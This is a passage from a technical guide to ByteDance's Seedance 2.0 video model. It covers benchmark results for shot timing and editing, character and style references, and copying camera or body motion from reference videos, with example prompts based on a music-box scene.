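| Type of prompt | Motion | Following the prompt | Next-best model for following |
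|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video: editing rhythm | 4.21 | 3.14 | Sora 2 Pro, 2.93 |
| Text-to-video: combined shot instructions | 3.86 | 3.29 | Kling 2.6, 2.71 |
| Text-to-video: long script | 3.57 | 3.29 | Sora 2 Pro, 3.00 |
| Image-to-video: 15-second script | 3.40 | 3.87 | Kling 3.0, 3.00 |
| Image-to-video: combined shot instructions | 3.47 | 3.53 | Seedance 1.5 pro, 3.07 |

The 4.21 motion score measures only movement, not the cuts. Raters also gave the editing-rhythm clips 4.00 for aesthetics.

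Editing rhythm has a 1.07-point gap between its motion and following scores, one of the three widest gaps in the 30 text-to-video categories. The other two are in framing and composition (1.12) and visual style (1.07). All three categories concern how to film a scene rather than what happens in it.

Because of this gap, a clip can look finished and still be wrong. The music-box clip might have beautiful lamplight and convincing hands but only four shots, or the woman might smile before the tune starts. A user who just wants an attractive scene can keep such a clip, but one with an approved script should check the number and content of the shots against the list before judging how the clip looks, and should expect to need several attempts.

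The samples behind these scores are small. The decimals are consistent with averages over 14 clips for editing rhythm and seven for long scripts, so changing one long-script clip's rating by a point would move that score by 0.14. The difference between 3.14 and 3.29 therefore means little, but a gap of more than a point is less likely to be due to chance.

Seedance 2.0 handled scripts best when given a starting image. It scored 3.87 on 15-second scripts, 0.87 above Kling 3.0 and also above its own 3.29 on long scripts in text-to-video. A starting image settles the characters and setting before the model has to handle the plot, which may explain why it scored higher than in text-to-video, although the two tests used different prompts.

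### An outside test of shot plans

ByteDance designed the test behind those scores. In an outside test, *Beyond Coherence* (Zeng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 13 models, including Seedance 2.0 and 2.5, on 295 plans for 15-second clips. The plans contain 1,228 shots, or about four per clip, averaging 3.6 seconds each. Each plan specifies the action and camera for every shot and the type of transition between shots.

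A program finds the cuts in the finished video. A vision-language model, which can analyse both pictures and text, then matches each stretch of video to a shot in the plan to check whether any shot is missing or has merged with its neighbour. Other programs and the vision-language model score the result, where 1 is the best possible score. Eleven film and editing experts rated 640 of the videos, and their ratings agreed closely with the automatic scores on the six measures they checked (average correlation 0.92).

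| Measure | Seedance 2.0 | Seedance 2.5 | Kling 3.0 | MiniMax H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of shots | 0.865 | 0.884 | 0.956 | 0.948 |
| Events in each shot | 0.800 | 0.766 | 0.737 | 0.815 |
| Length of each shot | 0.739 | 0.848 | 0.911 | 0.938 |
| Visual transition effects | 0.584 | 0.511 | 0.476 | 0.463 |
| Sound across cuts | 0.382 | 0.338 | 0.305 | 0.394 |

Seedance 2.0 was good at putting the right events into the shots but weaker at making each shot the right length, while the reverse was true of Kling 3.0. Seedance 2.5 was much better than 2.0 at shot length but scored lower on events and transitions, and the two versions' overall scores were almost the same (0.631 and 0.629).

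*CineDance* (2026) points out that some systems produce the requested number of shots but put the cuts in the wrong places because they divide the time too evenly. In the music-box story, equal shots of three seconds would put the second cut at 6 seconds instead of 5. The shot of the repairman looking at the box would run too long, and the shot of his hands winding it would be a second shorter.

Transitions also become harder as the number of shots grows. In Zeng and colleagues' test, Seedance 2.0's average transition score fell from 0.522 with two shots to 0.480 with three or four and 0.441 with five or six. These scores cover the timing of sound, cuts that depend on matching shapes or movement, and visual effects such as dissolves. Planning only hard cuts avoids some of the difficulty.

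Seedance 2.0 also does worse when a clip jumps between storylines. It scored 0.576 for editing styles that follow one continuous chain of events and 0.414 for styles that break the chain, such as cutting between a thief in a house and the owner driving home. All 13 models had the same weakness. The music-box story is one of the easier kinds because it stays in one room and moves forward in time.

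Zeng and colleagues argue that visual quality is a poor guide to editing skill. Across the 13 models, image quality correlated with seven editing measures at 0.32 to 0.49. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but with so few models the test could easily have missed a moderate link. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose Wan 2.7 was one of the models, which is a possible conflict of interest. Wan came second to last among the eight commercial models, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

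The researchers also tried making each shot separately and joining the results with an automated editing program. This raised Wan 2.7's score for shot length from 0.556 to 0.913, but lowered its score for matching sound to picture within a shot from 0.436 to 0.277. Synchronisation also worsened for the two other models they tried it on. They did not try the method with Seedance.

A Seedance user can do the same by hand when the timing has to be exact. Each clip lasts at least four seconds, so the user would have to generate at least 20 seconds of video for the five-shot story and then trim it to 15. The separate clips would also need references to keep the two characters consistent.

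### Faults in the cutting

A clip can have the right number of shots and still be badly cut. According to *Seedance 2.0*, ByteDance's raters check camera work for problems such as crossing the 180-degree line, redundant shots, mismatched shot sizes and uneven pacing.

The 180-degree line is an imaginary line through two people facing each other. If the camera stays on one side of it, each person keeps facing the same way on screen. In the music-box story, the woman faces right and the repairman faces left. If the camera crossed the line for shot 4, she would face left too, and they would seem to be looking at something outside the shop instead of at each other. Flipping the shot in an editing program can correct this, but it also reverses any lettering.

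A redundant shot shows viewers something they already know. For example, the model might follow the close-up of the hands with another from nearly the same position. In a 15-second clip, a redundant three-second shot takes up a fifth of the running time. Redundant shots are the easiest fault to repair, because the user can remove them if the cut doesn't disrupt the sound.

If two consecutive shots show the same person at almost the same size, the person seems to jump slightly at the cut. In a conversation, a more common problem is that one face fills the screen while the other person appears small and far away, which makes one seem more important for no reason. Naming the size of every shot in the prompt reduces both risks.

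Uneven pacing means shots are too long or too short for what happens in them. The clip might stay on the repairman after he has finished looking, then cut away from his hands before the lid opens. A change of pace can be appropriate, as when a chase uses much shorter shots than the scene before it.

ByteDance doesn't publish a separate score for each fault, but *PersonaShot* reports scores for related skills. With shot-by-shot prompts, Seedance scored 0.818 for respecting the 180-degree line and 0.813 for eyelines (whether people look in the right direction across a cut), but only 0.658 for matching the rhythm of the cuts to the story. All three scores were the highest in the test. They come from automated judges, whose eyeline ratings correlated at 0.65 with those of human experts on 25 sequences, so the scores are better suited to comparing models than to predicting how often a given fault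 will occur.

### How researchers tie a shot to its time

Seedance 1.0 learned to cut between shots by training on clips in which each shot had its own caption. ByteDance has not disclosed whether Seedance 2.0 connects a timing such as "5–9 s" to particular frames or treats it as ordinary words. Two research systems from 2026 explicitly connect timings to frames.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *MAVIN*, describe a system that makes clips of 3 to 15 seconds with up to six shots. The script has three levels: a description of the whole story, a description of each shot with its start and end times, and a description of each character's looks and voice. To keep details of one shot from leaking into another, MAVIN blocks the words that belong to other shots by changing the attention calculation:

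attention weights = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d* + log *M*)

Here *Q* represents positions in the video, *K* represents words in the script, and *d* is the number of values in each vector the operation compares. For each position and word, *M* is 1 if the position may use the word and 0 if not. The logarithm of 1 is 0, which changes nothing, but the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, which reduces the word's weight to zero. In the music-box story, the frames at 6 seconds could use the general description and the words about winding the key, but not the words about the woman's smile.

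To measure the result, the researchers compare the cuts in the video with those in the script:

shot transition accuracy = exp(−(*E* + *δU*) / *N*)

*E* is the total error, in frames, of the matched cuts, *U* is the number of missing or extra cuts, *δ* is the fixed penalty for each missing or extra cut, and *N* is the number of frames in the clip. MAVIN scored 0.990, compared with 0.600 for EchoShot and 0.573 for LTX-2. In a 15-second clip of 360 frames with no missing or extra cuts, a score of 0.990 corresponds to a total error of about four frames.

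Most of the gain appears to come from the restriction on attention. MAVIN builds on a model called Ovi, which scored 0.499. When Liu and colleagues trained Ovi on their data without the new design, it reached only 0.544. Removing the restriction from MAVIN reduced its score from 0.989 to 0.558. MAVIN also scored 0.976 on scripts based on 240 newly collected YouTube videos, so its accuracy isn't limited to material like its training set.

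A language model can write the three-level script from a user's plain prompt. It divides the prompt into timed shots, links any references to the characters, and adds camera directions and dialogue. In a small study, 25 volunteers rated 20 of these scripts, and 94.6% of the ratings were "acceptable" or "perfect".

MAVIN's shots have fixed windows, but in films the sound often crosses a cut. In a J-cut, viewers hear the next scene before they see it. In an L-cut, the sound of the old shot continues over the new one, for example when the film cuts to a listener while the other person is still speaking. *Découpage* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives picture and sound separate timings on a shared timeline. A cut changes which words can guide the picture, while each line of dialogue keeps its own start and end times.

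This can make the model move the listener's lips to the speaker's words. Découpage therefore calculates a second version of the sound signal without speech. When the script puts the speaker off screen, that version guides the picture, so the listener's mouth does not follow the voice. The soundtrack still contains the line. The mechanism reduced a measure of unwanted lip movement from 1.78 to 0.33 and added less than 2% to the computing time.

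Wang and colleagues tested Découpage on 200 scripts for 15-second scenes. One has five shots, two speakers, a line that runs across a cut, and a silent ending. The main score for cuts, F1, combines the share of requested cuts that appear within half a second of the requested time and the share of actual cuts that match a requested one. If the music-box clip cut at 3, 6, 9 and 12 seconds when the requested times were 3, 5, 9 and 12, three of the four cuts would match and the score would be 0.75.

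| Model | Cut F1 | Average error in number of cuts | Dialogue lines within their time window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Découpage | 0.99 | 0.05 | 93.0% |
| MiniMax H3 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 42.0% |
| LTX-2.3 | 0.26 | 1.23 | 52.7% |

Without the timetables, Découpage's cut score fell to 0.34 on a subset of the scripts. The system doesn't support people talking over each other, and MiniMax H3 scored higher for matching lips to speech.

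Wang and colleagues describe Seedance 2.0 but did not test it. Liu and colleagues, some of whom work on Kuaishou's competing Kling models, compared MAVIN with other research systems and did not test Seedance 2.0 either.

MiniMax H3 did better than Seedance 2.0 on both the number and the length of shots in Zeng and colleagues' test, yet few of H3's cuts fell within half a second of the requested time in the Découpage test. Seedance 2.0 may well miss many cuts by that standard too, though this is a rough, indirect comparison, and the two tests used different scripts. Until someone measures Seedance 2.0's cut timing directly, it is safer to treat the times in a shot list as approximate.

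## Keeping characters and style the same across shots

For the music-box story to work, viewers must recognise the woman who smiles in the fourth shot as the one who put down the box in the first. How hard it is to keep her looking the same depends mainly on whether the two shots belong to the same clip.

### Within one clip and between clips

The model generates the shots in a clip together, and they only have to match each other. If the prompt asks for a woman in a yellow raincoat, any such woman will do as long as she looks the same in every shot. She may still change a little, for example between a distant view and a close-up.

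When a woman from one clip appears in a second, the model has only the prompt and the references to make her look the same. Even a long description can't fully specify a face. A photograph gives more detail, but it shows her from one angle and in one light, so the model has to fill in the rest again for each clip.

In *Complementary Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Consistent Long-Form Video Generation*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference references make. They used Seedance 2.0 to produce 35 stories, requesting each five-second shot separately. An AI judge then compared the characters, objects and places across shots and scored their consistency, with 1 as the best possible score.

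| What has to stay the same | Prompt only | With up to five frames from earlier shots |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.406 | 0.893 |
| Objects | 0.579 | 0.878 |
| Places | 0.563 | 0.851 |

Characters scored lowest without references and highest with them. Seedance's moderation rules limited the characters to 2D cartoons, so the scores may not carry over to realistic faces. The judge, like Seedance, was a ByteDance model, though it rated every method in the study.

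### Preparing references for a character

A subject reference can be an image or a video. For images, the procedure has five steps:

1. **Choose the views.** Luma AI recommends clean, well-lit pictures from several angles. A front view shows the face and a side view the profile. A close-up is useful for anything that has to stay exact, such as a badge.
2. **Use one picture per view.** fal's *How To Use Seedance 2.5* (2026), a guide written by BytePlus, warns that collages of several views are usually less stable than separate images. The guide is for the newer model, but the advice probably applies to 2.0 as well.
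3. **Explain that the pictures show one person.** Otherwise the model could treat two views as two people. In the guide's example, four pictures show a folding lamp from different sides, and the prompt asks for only one lamp in the video.
4. **Give each character a name and a file.** A phrase such as "images 1 to 4 show the four characters" doesn't specify who is who.
5. **Use the name in every shot.** "She" is ambiguous as soon as the scene has two women in it.

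For the music-box story, the opening of the prompt could be:

> @Image1 shows the Customer from the front, and @Image2 shows the same woman from the side. Use her face, hair and coat, but not the backgrounds. @Image3 shows the Repairman. Use his face, hair and apron, but not the background. There is only one Customer and one Repairman. Do not swap their faces or clothes.

The shot list then uses these names, as in "The Customer puts a music box on the counter" and "Close-up of the Customer's face". It doesn't describe her coat because the picture already shows it.

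The nine-image limit is tight for a larger cast. Three views each of two characters use six images, leaving three for the shop, the music box and a style reference.

A video of the character shows things a still can't, such as how her face changes when she turns her head or speaks. It is most useful when she moves a lot or the camera moves around her. A still is easier to prepare for an invented character and may be enough if she mostly faces the camera.

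The prompt has to exclude anything else unwanted in the reference video, such as the background. fal's guide recommends 5 to 10 seconds of video per subject for Seedance 2.5. Seedance 2.0 limits the combined length of all reference videos to 15 seconds, so two characters could have about seven seconds each.

### What the scores suggest about the choice of reference

Seedance 2.0 scored highest in all four tests below, which come from ByteDance's technical report, *Seedance 2.0*. In each cell, the first number is task following (1 to 3) and the second is reference alignment (1 to 5). A dash means ByteDance gives no score.

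| Reference | Seedance 2.0 | Kling O1 | Kling 3 Omni | Vidu Q2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject from an image | 2.80 / 3.18 | 2.71 / 2.71 | 2.50 / 2.55 | 2.58 / 1.91 |
| Subject from a video | 2.95 / 3.35 | – | 2.67 / 2.50 | 2.50 / 2.00 |
| Subject from an image and a voice recording | 2.29 / 2.37 | – | 2.11 / 2.05 | – |
| Style | 2.57 / 2.37 | 1.96 / 1.84 | – | 2.15 / 1.85 |

When given an image of the subject, Seedance 2.0 nearly always did the right kind of task. For task following, 80% of its clips got full marks and the rest got a 2. But its alignment score was 3.18, only slightly above the middle of the scale. Users can expect a person who resembles the picture, but may need several attempts to get a close match.

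Video references did slightly better than images on both measures, and 95% of the clips got full marks for task following. This could mean 19 out of 20 clips, in which case changing one clip's alignment rating by a point would move the average by 0.05. Video's 0.17 lead is too small to justify filming someone specially, but a reference video is worth trying if the user already has a good one of the character.

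Scores are much lower when a voice recording is added to the image. ByteDance concludes that combining the two remains difficult. The scores don't show whether the face, the voice or the match between them was at fault. If the face matters most, it is safer to leave out the recording and describe the voice in the prompt.

ByteDance also tested a "first video" reference, which it doesn't define. Judging by its list of tasks, this is probably a video that provides both the person's looks and their voice. With this reference, Seedance 2.0 scored 2.89 for task following and 3.27 for alignment, compared with 3.00 and 3.27 for Sora 2, 2.91 and 2.82 for Kling 3 Omni, and 2.68 and 2.42 for Wan 2.6. If that reading is right, a video of the character speaking works much better than a picture with a separate recording.

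### Preparing references for a style

Seedance 2.0 accepts an image or a video as a style reference, either alone or with an image of a subject. ByteDance doesn't publish separate scores for these four combinations, so the choice depends on the style. An image is enough for colours, brushstrokes or paper texture. A video is more useful when the style involves movement, such as the slight jerkiness of stop-motion animation.

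Judging by the scores, style is harder to copy than a person. Only 60% of the clips got full marks for task following, and judging by the average, most of the others got a 2. The alignment score of 2.37 is well below the middle of the scale. One likely reason is that a style has no outline, so to copy a painting's style, the model has to separate the brushwork from the people and houses it depicts.

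The prompt can help by making this separation explicit:

> Take the brushstrokes and muted colours from @Image4. Do not use the people or buildings in it. Show the Customer, the Repairman and the shop in this style in every shot.

This matters most when the style and the subject come from different files. ByteDance's raters found that rival models often treated such requests as instructions to edit one of the pictures. Scenario, a platform that offers Seedance, warns in its guide *Seedance 2.0* that files without a clear purpose can cause "face morphing" or a drifting style.

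A written description alone is less dependable. On text-to-video prompts about visual style, Seedance 2.0 scored 4.14 out of 5 for aesthetics but only 2.93 for following the prompt. Sora 2 Pro had the next-highest score for following the prompt, at 2.62.

Another option is to supply a first frame that is already in the right style. *Seedance 2.0* reports that the model preserved felt, oil painting and gongbi (a detailed kind of Chinese brush painting) styles and adapted the movement to suit them. But the API doesn't allow references alongside a first frame.

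For a series of clips, the user should use the same style file and wording in every request. Using pictures of the characters already in that style probably helps too. With an ordinary photograph, the model has to turn the face into a painting again for each clip, and the results may differ.

### Carrying a character into the next clip

Frames from the first clip may be the best references for the second. Wei and colleagues compared four ways of supplying references to Seedance 2.0. Two, ViMax and VideoMemory, made reference pictures with ByteDance's image generator, Seedream 5.0, and scored 0.743 and 0.720 for overall consistency. The other two reused frames from earlier shots. StoryMem scored 0.843, and the researchers' own method scored 0.867.

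The researchers suggest that a specially made portrait may differ from how the video model draws the character. The portrait also leaves out the surroundings and the other people in the scene.

Their method chooses frames that complement each other. A program gives a frame 3 points for each character it shows that the next shot needs, 2 for the place and 1.5 for each object. Once a chosen frame shows something clearly, later frames get only a fifth as many points for showing it again.

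Suppose the next music-box clip needs both people, the shop and the box, and there is room for two frames. A picture of both people in the shop scores 8, one of the woman alone in the shop scores 5, and a close-up of the box scores 1.5. The program chooses the picture of both people first. The score for the picture of the woman then drops to 1, so the program chooses the close-up next. Taking the two highest original scores would have left out the box.

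A language model then writes an instruction for each frame. In one story, the Little Prince leaves his planet and visits a merchant on another. Without these instructions, the old planet's volcanoes and rose appeared on the new one, because they were in the frame that showed his face. A user can prevent this by asking for the prince's appearance and excluding the scenery.

These refinements matter less than having references. The score for characters fell from 0.893 to 0.851 without the written instructions, to 0.866 with a simple ranking of frames, and to 0.406 without any references. A user who saves a few sharp frames from each clip will probably get most of the benefit.

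The references also have to match the current point in the plot. In another story, a girl called Fiona changes from a green dress into a hoodie with a smiley face and has to keep it on. A frame from before the change has the right face but the wrong clothes, so the user can either replace it or specify that it is a reference only for her face.

### Mixed-up, missing and duplicated subjects

ByteDance acknowledges in its launch announcement that Seedance 2.0 still has problems with keeping several subjects consistent and with rendering text accurately.

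The model can give one character's features to another. Fiona's hoodie had belonged to a boy called Leo, and in a later shot made with frames chosen by StoryMem, Seedance 2.0 drew Leo in her place. The shared hoodie may well have caused the error. Characters with different hair, builds and colours are easier to keep apart, and it is best not to have them swap clothes.

The model can also leave out a character or show the same one twice. *Seedance 2.0* lists both faults under continuation, where the model adds new shots to an uploaded clip, but doesn't report how often they occur. They could also occur in an ordinary clip with many references.

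Seedance 2.0 seems to have more trouble keeping larger groups consistent. In image-to-video, it scored 3.00 for preserving the starting image in scenes of group movement and 3.82 in scenes where subjects of the same type interacted. Its scores for following the prompt were 2.88 and 3.91, respectively. These averages probably come from only about ten clips each. The model did better at matching several subjects to their written descriptions in text-to-video, where it scored 3.86 and Kling 3.0 scored 3.14.

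For Seedance 2.5, fal's guide recommends no more than eight subjects in reference images and five in reference videos, and warns that more may make results less stable. There is no such recommendation for 2.0, but with only nine images available, a user would run out of images for useful views of each character well before reaching eight characters.

Written text can also change between shots. A shop sign might lose a letter, or the brand name on a package might turn into something that only looks like writing. Seedance 2.0 scored between 3.31 and 3.57 out of 5 for following text-to-video prompts that involved lettering. These scores were the highest in the comparison but are too low for a product label that has to be correct. The guide recommends using editing software for signs and specifications that must be exact. In the music-box story, the simplest solution is a shop window without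 a name.

### Checking a clip for changes

Many of these faults are easy to miss while the clip plays, because each shot looks fine on its own. To check for them, a user can save one frame from each shot and compare the frames side by side.

The face, clothes and background need separate checks. *MSBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-shot video, measures them separately. In one of its examples, a woman's face changes between shots while her clothing stays similar. In another, a theatre's chairs and decorations change although the script places both shots in the same hall. Cropping the frames to the faces makes a changed face easier to notice, since similar clothing can hide it. It also helps to count the people in each frame and read any lettering one character at a time.

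The same woman may appear in all five shots and still not look like the woman in the photograph, so it is worth comparing the frames with the reference as well as with each other. *MuSS* (2026), another benchmark, therefore scores likeness to the reference and likeness between shots separately. It also penalises models that copy the reference's pose, because a copied pose may look like a perfect match but will be wrong when the story requires the character to turn around.

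### How other systems keep characters consistent

ByteDance has not explained how Seedance 2.0 preserves a character's identity, but researchers have published several methods for other systems. Wei and colleagues describe the main ones.

HoloCine and CineTrans generate several shots together and use attention to connect them. Other systems generate a story in order and carry information forward. LongLive2.0 and ShotStream keep part of this information inside the network, where users can't inspect or edit it.

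StoryMem saves actual frames instead. Its standard version supplies up to ten, three as permanent anchors and seven from recent shots, so a character who has been away for a long time can drop out of the recent frames. Wei and colleagues' method avoids this by searching frames saved from the whole story.

GroundShot reads the complete script first and begins with shots that show each character, object or place clearly. It then uses those shots as references for the others, whatever their order in the story. This requires a finished script, so it is less suitable for someone who makes up the plot along the way.

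In Wei and colleagues' test, their own method with Seedance 2.0 scored 0.893 for character consistency, well above ShotStream (0.579), LongLive2.0 (0.564) and HoloCine (0.313). The other systems used their own video models, so the gap doesn't come from the handling of references alone. LongLive2.0 had the highest score on a separate measure of visual similarity, 0.869 compared with 0.825. Two pictures can be similar overall and still differ in a detail that matters to the story, such as who is wearing the hoodie.

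Seedance users can copy GroundShot's order of work by hand. They would first make the clip that shows every character most clearly, even if it comes late in the story, and then use its frames as references for the other clips.

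## Copying camera work and motion from a reference video

References can supply movement as well as appearance. A user who has filmed a motorcycle while slowly circling it can ask Seedance 2.0 for the same camera movement around a music box. A video used this way is a motion reference, because the model should reproduce its movement with new content.

ByteDance says the model can copy motion, camera movement and visual effects from uploaded files. A user may want to copy a video's camera path, a body's movement, an effect (a change in how something looks, such as a vase breaking up into petals) or the rhythm of the cuts. Most videos contain at least two of these, so the prompt has to specify which one to copy and exclude the rest.

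### Why show a movement instead of describing it

A text prompt like "The camera circles the box" doesn't specify details such as the camera's height, its distance from the box or whether it slows down at the end, while a reference video shows them frame by frame.

Showing is most attractive when the clip also has to match a picture. In *Seedance 2.0*, ByteDance tested advanced camera movement both from a prompt alone and from a prompt with a starting image. All the scores are out of 5:

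| Test | Measure | Seedance 2.0 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video | Motion | 3.77 | Kling 3.0, 3.23 |
| Text-to-video | Following the prompt | 3.46 | Kling 3.0, 2.85 |
| Image-to-video | Motion | 2.71 | Kling 3.0, 2.71 |
| Image-to-video | Following the prompt | 3.14 | Kling 2.6, 2.86 |
| Image-to-video | Preserving the image | 3.00 | Kling 3.0 and Seedance 1.5 pro, 2.71 |

Seedance 2.0 handled these movements fairly well from text alone, but no model scored above 3.14 on any measure when given a starting image. One likely reason is that a moving camera reveals things outside the picture, which the model has to invent without changing what the picture already shows. The image-to-video averages probably come from only seven clips each.

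The evidence for effects is more direct. *OmniTransfer* (2026), a paper by Zhang, Wu and colleagues at a ByteDance research lab, describes a system that copies several kinds of movement from a video. The researchers tested it on 50 effects that it had not seen in training. For comparison, they gave two ordinary image-to-video models, Seedance 1.0 and Wan 2.1, a language model's written description of each effect. Twenty volunteers rated how faithfully each clip reproduced the effect. OmniTransfer scored 3.45 out of 5, Seedance 1.0 scored 1.95 and Wan 2.1 scored 1.81.

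The comparison with Wan is more informative because OmniTransfer is built on Wan 2.1. But the reference video doesn't account for all of the gain, since the researchers also gave OmniTransfer extra training and a better component for interpreting the request. Neither they nor ByteDance tested Seedance 2.0 on the same movement with and without a reference video.

### Copying a camera path

ByteDance's launch announcement has no sample prompt for copying movement from a video, so the four prompts in this section are illustrations, not records of tests. In the first, @Video1 shows the motorcycle in a garage:

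> Copy only the camera movement from @Video1. The camera starts low in front of the subject, circles it to the left and rises slowly. The subject is the music box in @Image1, which stands still on a wooden counter in a repair shop. Do not use the motorcycle, the garage or the lighting from @Video1.

The prompt describes the movement even though the reference video shows it. The written description gives the model a second, matching source and gives the user something to check the generated clip against.

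A garage door behind the counter is an obvious sign that the model has copied too much from the reference. A box that turns while the camera stays still is easier to miss. Each frame of the reference shows a new side of the motorcycle, which would also happen if the motorcycle were turning on a turntable. If the shop wall doesn't move behind the box, the camera isn't circling it.

A difference in size between the original subject and the new one can also cause trouble. A camera might circle a motorcycle from three metres away, but the same path around a music box in a small shop would go through the wall. The model has to shrink the path to fit the new scene, which is easier when the reference was filmed around an object of similar size.

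### Copying a body's movement

Here, @Video1 shows a woman dancing on a stage, and the repairman from the music-box story has to perform her dance:

> The Repairman in @Image1 dances on the shop floor. Copy the dance steps and arm movements from @Video1, in the same order and at the same speed. Keep his face, build, grey apron and heavy boots. Keep the camera still and his whole body in view. Do not use the dancer, her dress, the stage or the camera movement from @Video1.

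If Seedance 2.0 copies the wrong features of the reference video, the repairman may become slimmer, his apron may swing like a skirt, or stage lights may appear in the shop. It can also copy the video's camera movement, which is why the prompt asks for a still camera.

The model can also copy too little. ByteDance's raters found that rival models often failed to reproduce complete body movements, so the arms and feet are worth checking separately. Both files should show the whole body, because if the portrait ends at the waist, the model has to generate the man's legs as well as move them.

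Most dance videos show a real face, so upload filters may reject them even if the user only wants to copy the steps. A video of an animated figure avoids this problem.

### Copying an effect

In this example, @Video1 shows a vase turning into petals:

> After two seconds, the music box in @Image1 breaks up from the top down into small brass gears, which drift upwards and fade. Copy the speed and direction of the break-up from @Video1. Do not use the vase, the petals or the table.

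If petals appear among the gears, the model has copied the material along with the movement. This is particularly likely with effects because the material is often part of the effect. Another user might want the music box to turn into petals, and a prompt that only asks for "the effect in @Video1" could mean either.

Of the four models in ByteDance's reference-to-video comparison, only Seedance 2.0 accepts effects references. It accepts them alone or combined with a reference image or a first frame. ByteDance says the model reproduces effects better than competing models but publishes no separate score for effects.

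### Copying the rhythm of cuts

A user might like the pace of a trailer and want to borrow it:

> Copy only the timing of the cuts from @Video1. Do not use its pictures, people or sound. Show four shots: the closed music box, the key, the turning cylinder and the Customer's face.

The result may be a single unbroken shot or have cuts in other places. A shot that resembles one from the trailer suggests that the model has copied the pictures.

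Copying the timing of cuts is the least promising use of a reference video. In the outside test described below, Seedance 2.0 reproduced only 4.17% of the cuts at the right time. It is better to pause the trailer at each cut and write the times into a shot list. If the cuts fall at 2, 3 and 4 seconds, the list begins "0–2 s: the closed music box". As with any shot list, the model may follow these times only roughly.

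### ByteDance's motion scores and the first-frame trade-off

ByteDance's report compares four models on motion references:

| Model | Task following (1–3) | Reference alignment (1–5) | First-frame preservation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 2.60 | 2.64 | 2.71 |
| Kling 3 Omni | 2.20 | 1.97 | 4.31 |
| Kling O1 | 2.19 | 1.68 | 3.46 |
| Vidu Q2 Pro | 1.92 | 1.14 | 2.57 |

Seedance 2.0 usually attempted the right task, scoring four fifths of the way up the scale for task-following. Its alignment score was only two fifths of the way up, so users can expect a recognisable version of the movement more often than an exact copy. The alignment score was also lower than the model's score for matching a subject to an image.

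Kling 3 Omni preserved the first frame far better than Seedance 2.0. ByteDance explains that Kling tends to leave this frame almost unchanged and then produces weaker movement, while Seedance 2.0 produces more movement but preserves less of the frame.

Matching the photograph and following the video's motion conflict whenever the two start with different poses. If the repairman's arms are folded in the photograph but the dance begins with both arms in the air, the model can open on the photograph and have him join the dance late, or it can raise his arms at once and no longer match the photograph. A clip with little movement also gives the model fewer chances to distort his face or apron.

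The conflict doesn't fully explain the scores, because Vidu Q2 Pro scored low on both measures. In ordinary image-to-video, which has no reference video to conflict with the image, Seedance 2.0 preserved the image better than Kling 3.0, scoring 3.31 to Kling's 3.18.

In a dance or a fight, the movement usually matters most, and a slightly different opening may not matter. Preserving the first frame matters more for a product with lettering, a portrait a client has approved, or a clip that has to continue from an earlier one. In those cases, a Seedance user can choose strict first-frame mode and describe the movement in words, because the API doesn't accept a reference video in that mode.

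ByteDance nevertheless lists a motion reference combined with a first frame as a task that Seedance 2.0 supports. It doesn't say whether its testers used a strict first frame or an ordinary reference image that the prompt placed at the start. If they used a reference image, that might explain part of the low score.

The simplest way to reduce the conflict is to trim the video so that it begins in a pose close to the one in the photograph. It also helps if the person is about the same size and faces the same way in both.

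### An outside test of camera copying

ByteDance counts motion references as one task and doesn't publish a separate score for copying camera work.

In *OmniDirector* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues introduce a system for copying camera movement. They tested it against Seedance 2.0 and two other systems on 1,094 samples from the web, including advertisements and film scenes. The reference videos included both single-shot and multi-shot clips. They used a program to estimate the camera's path in each reference and each new clip, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to check for content that had leaked from the reference into the new clip.

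| System | Average rotation error | Average error in direction of travel | Cuts less than three frames off | Leakage rate, by shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 8.33° | 49.98° | 4.17% | 20.90% |
| CamCloneMaster | 4.11° | 27.45° | 2.20% | 11.59% |
| LTX-LoRA | 5.67° | 26.96° | 38.94% | 56.52% |
| OmniDirector | 2.64° | 16.84° | 96.52% | 3.38% |

Seedance 2.0 was the least accurate at copying camera movement. Its 50° error in the direction of travel is slightly more than the 45° between moving straight ahead and moving diagonally, but less than the 90° average error for random directions. It copied turns more accurately, with 56.49% of rotations within 4° of the reference, while only 29.07% of directions of travel were within 20°.

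Leakage affected about one shot in five but only 4.43% of frames, which suggests that leaked content was often visible for just part of a shot. A user who checks one frame per shot could therefore miss it.

LTX-LoRA's score for cuts is less impressive than it looks. The researchers attribute its cuts to leakage, meaning that the model reproduced parts of the reference video, including the cuts.

The figures warrant caution. The researchers work on the Kling team at Kuaishou, a direct competitor of ByteDance. They ran Seedance 2.0 in its reference mode but don't give the prompts, and a prompt that failed to exclude the original content would have raised the leakage rate. The scoring also favours OmniDirector, because the same program measured the camera paths and prepares OmniDirector's input. If the program misjudges a path, OmniDirector copies the mistake and still gets a good score. The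 program that finds the cuts is also used for both scoring and preparing the input.

This bias can't explain why Seedance 2.0 also trailed CamCloneMaster, which doesn't use either program as input. Seedance 2.0 may be good enough when the camera path only has to feel similar to the reference. The test gives little reason to rely on it when the path has to match existing footage, for example when an editor wants to combine the generated shot with that footage.

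### Extracting the movement first

ByteDance has not disclosed how Seedance 2.0 copies movement. Most published systems either reduce the reference video to a description of its movement or feed the whole video to the model.

A program can describe body movement by marking the joints in every frame and connecting them into a stick figure, called a pose. Optical flow is more general and records how far each pixel moves from one frame to the next. For camera movement, the description is a list of the camera's positions and angles.

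Poses and optical flow are tied to places in the picture. If the dancer's hand is in the top left corner in frame 40, a model that follows her pose will put the new character's hand there too. *Video-As-Prompt* (Bian, Chen et al., 2025) calls such signals pixel-aligned. They work well when the new clip has the same layout as the reference, but forcing a match between different layouts produces what the paper calls copy-and-paste artefacts.

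This approach is therefore likely to produce errors in body shape. A heavy man animated with a slim dancer's skeleton may end up with her proportions. Zhang and colleagues note that aligning a character to a skeleton can lose details of the character's appearance, and that the method is difficult to extend to scenes with several people. Optical flow combines body and camera movement, so a model that follows it can't easily copy one without the other.

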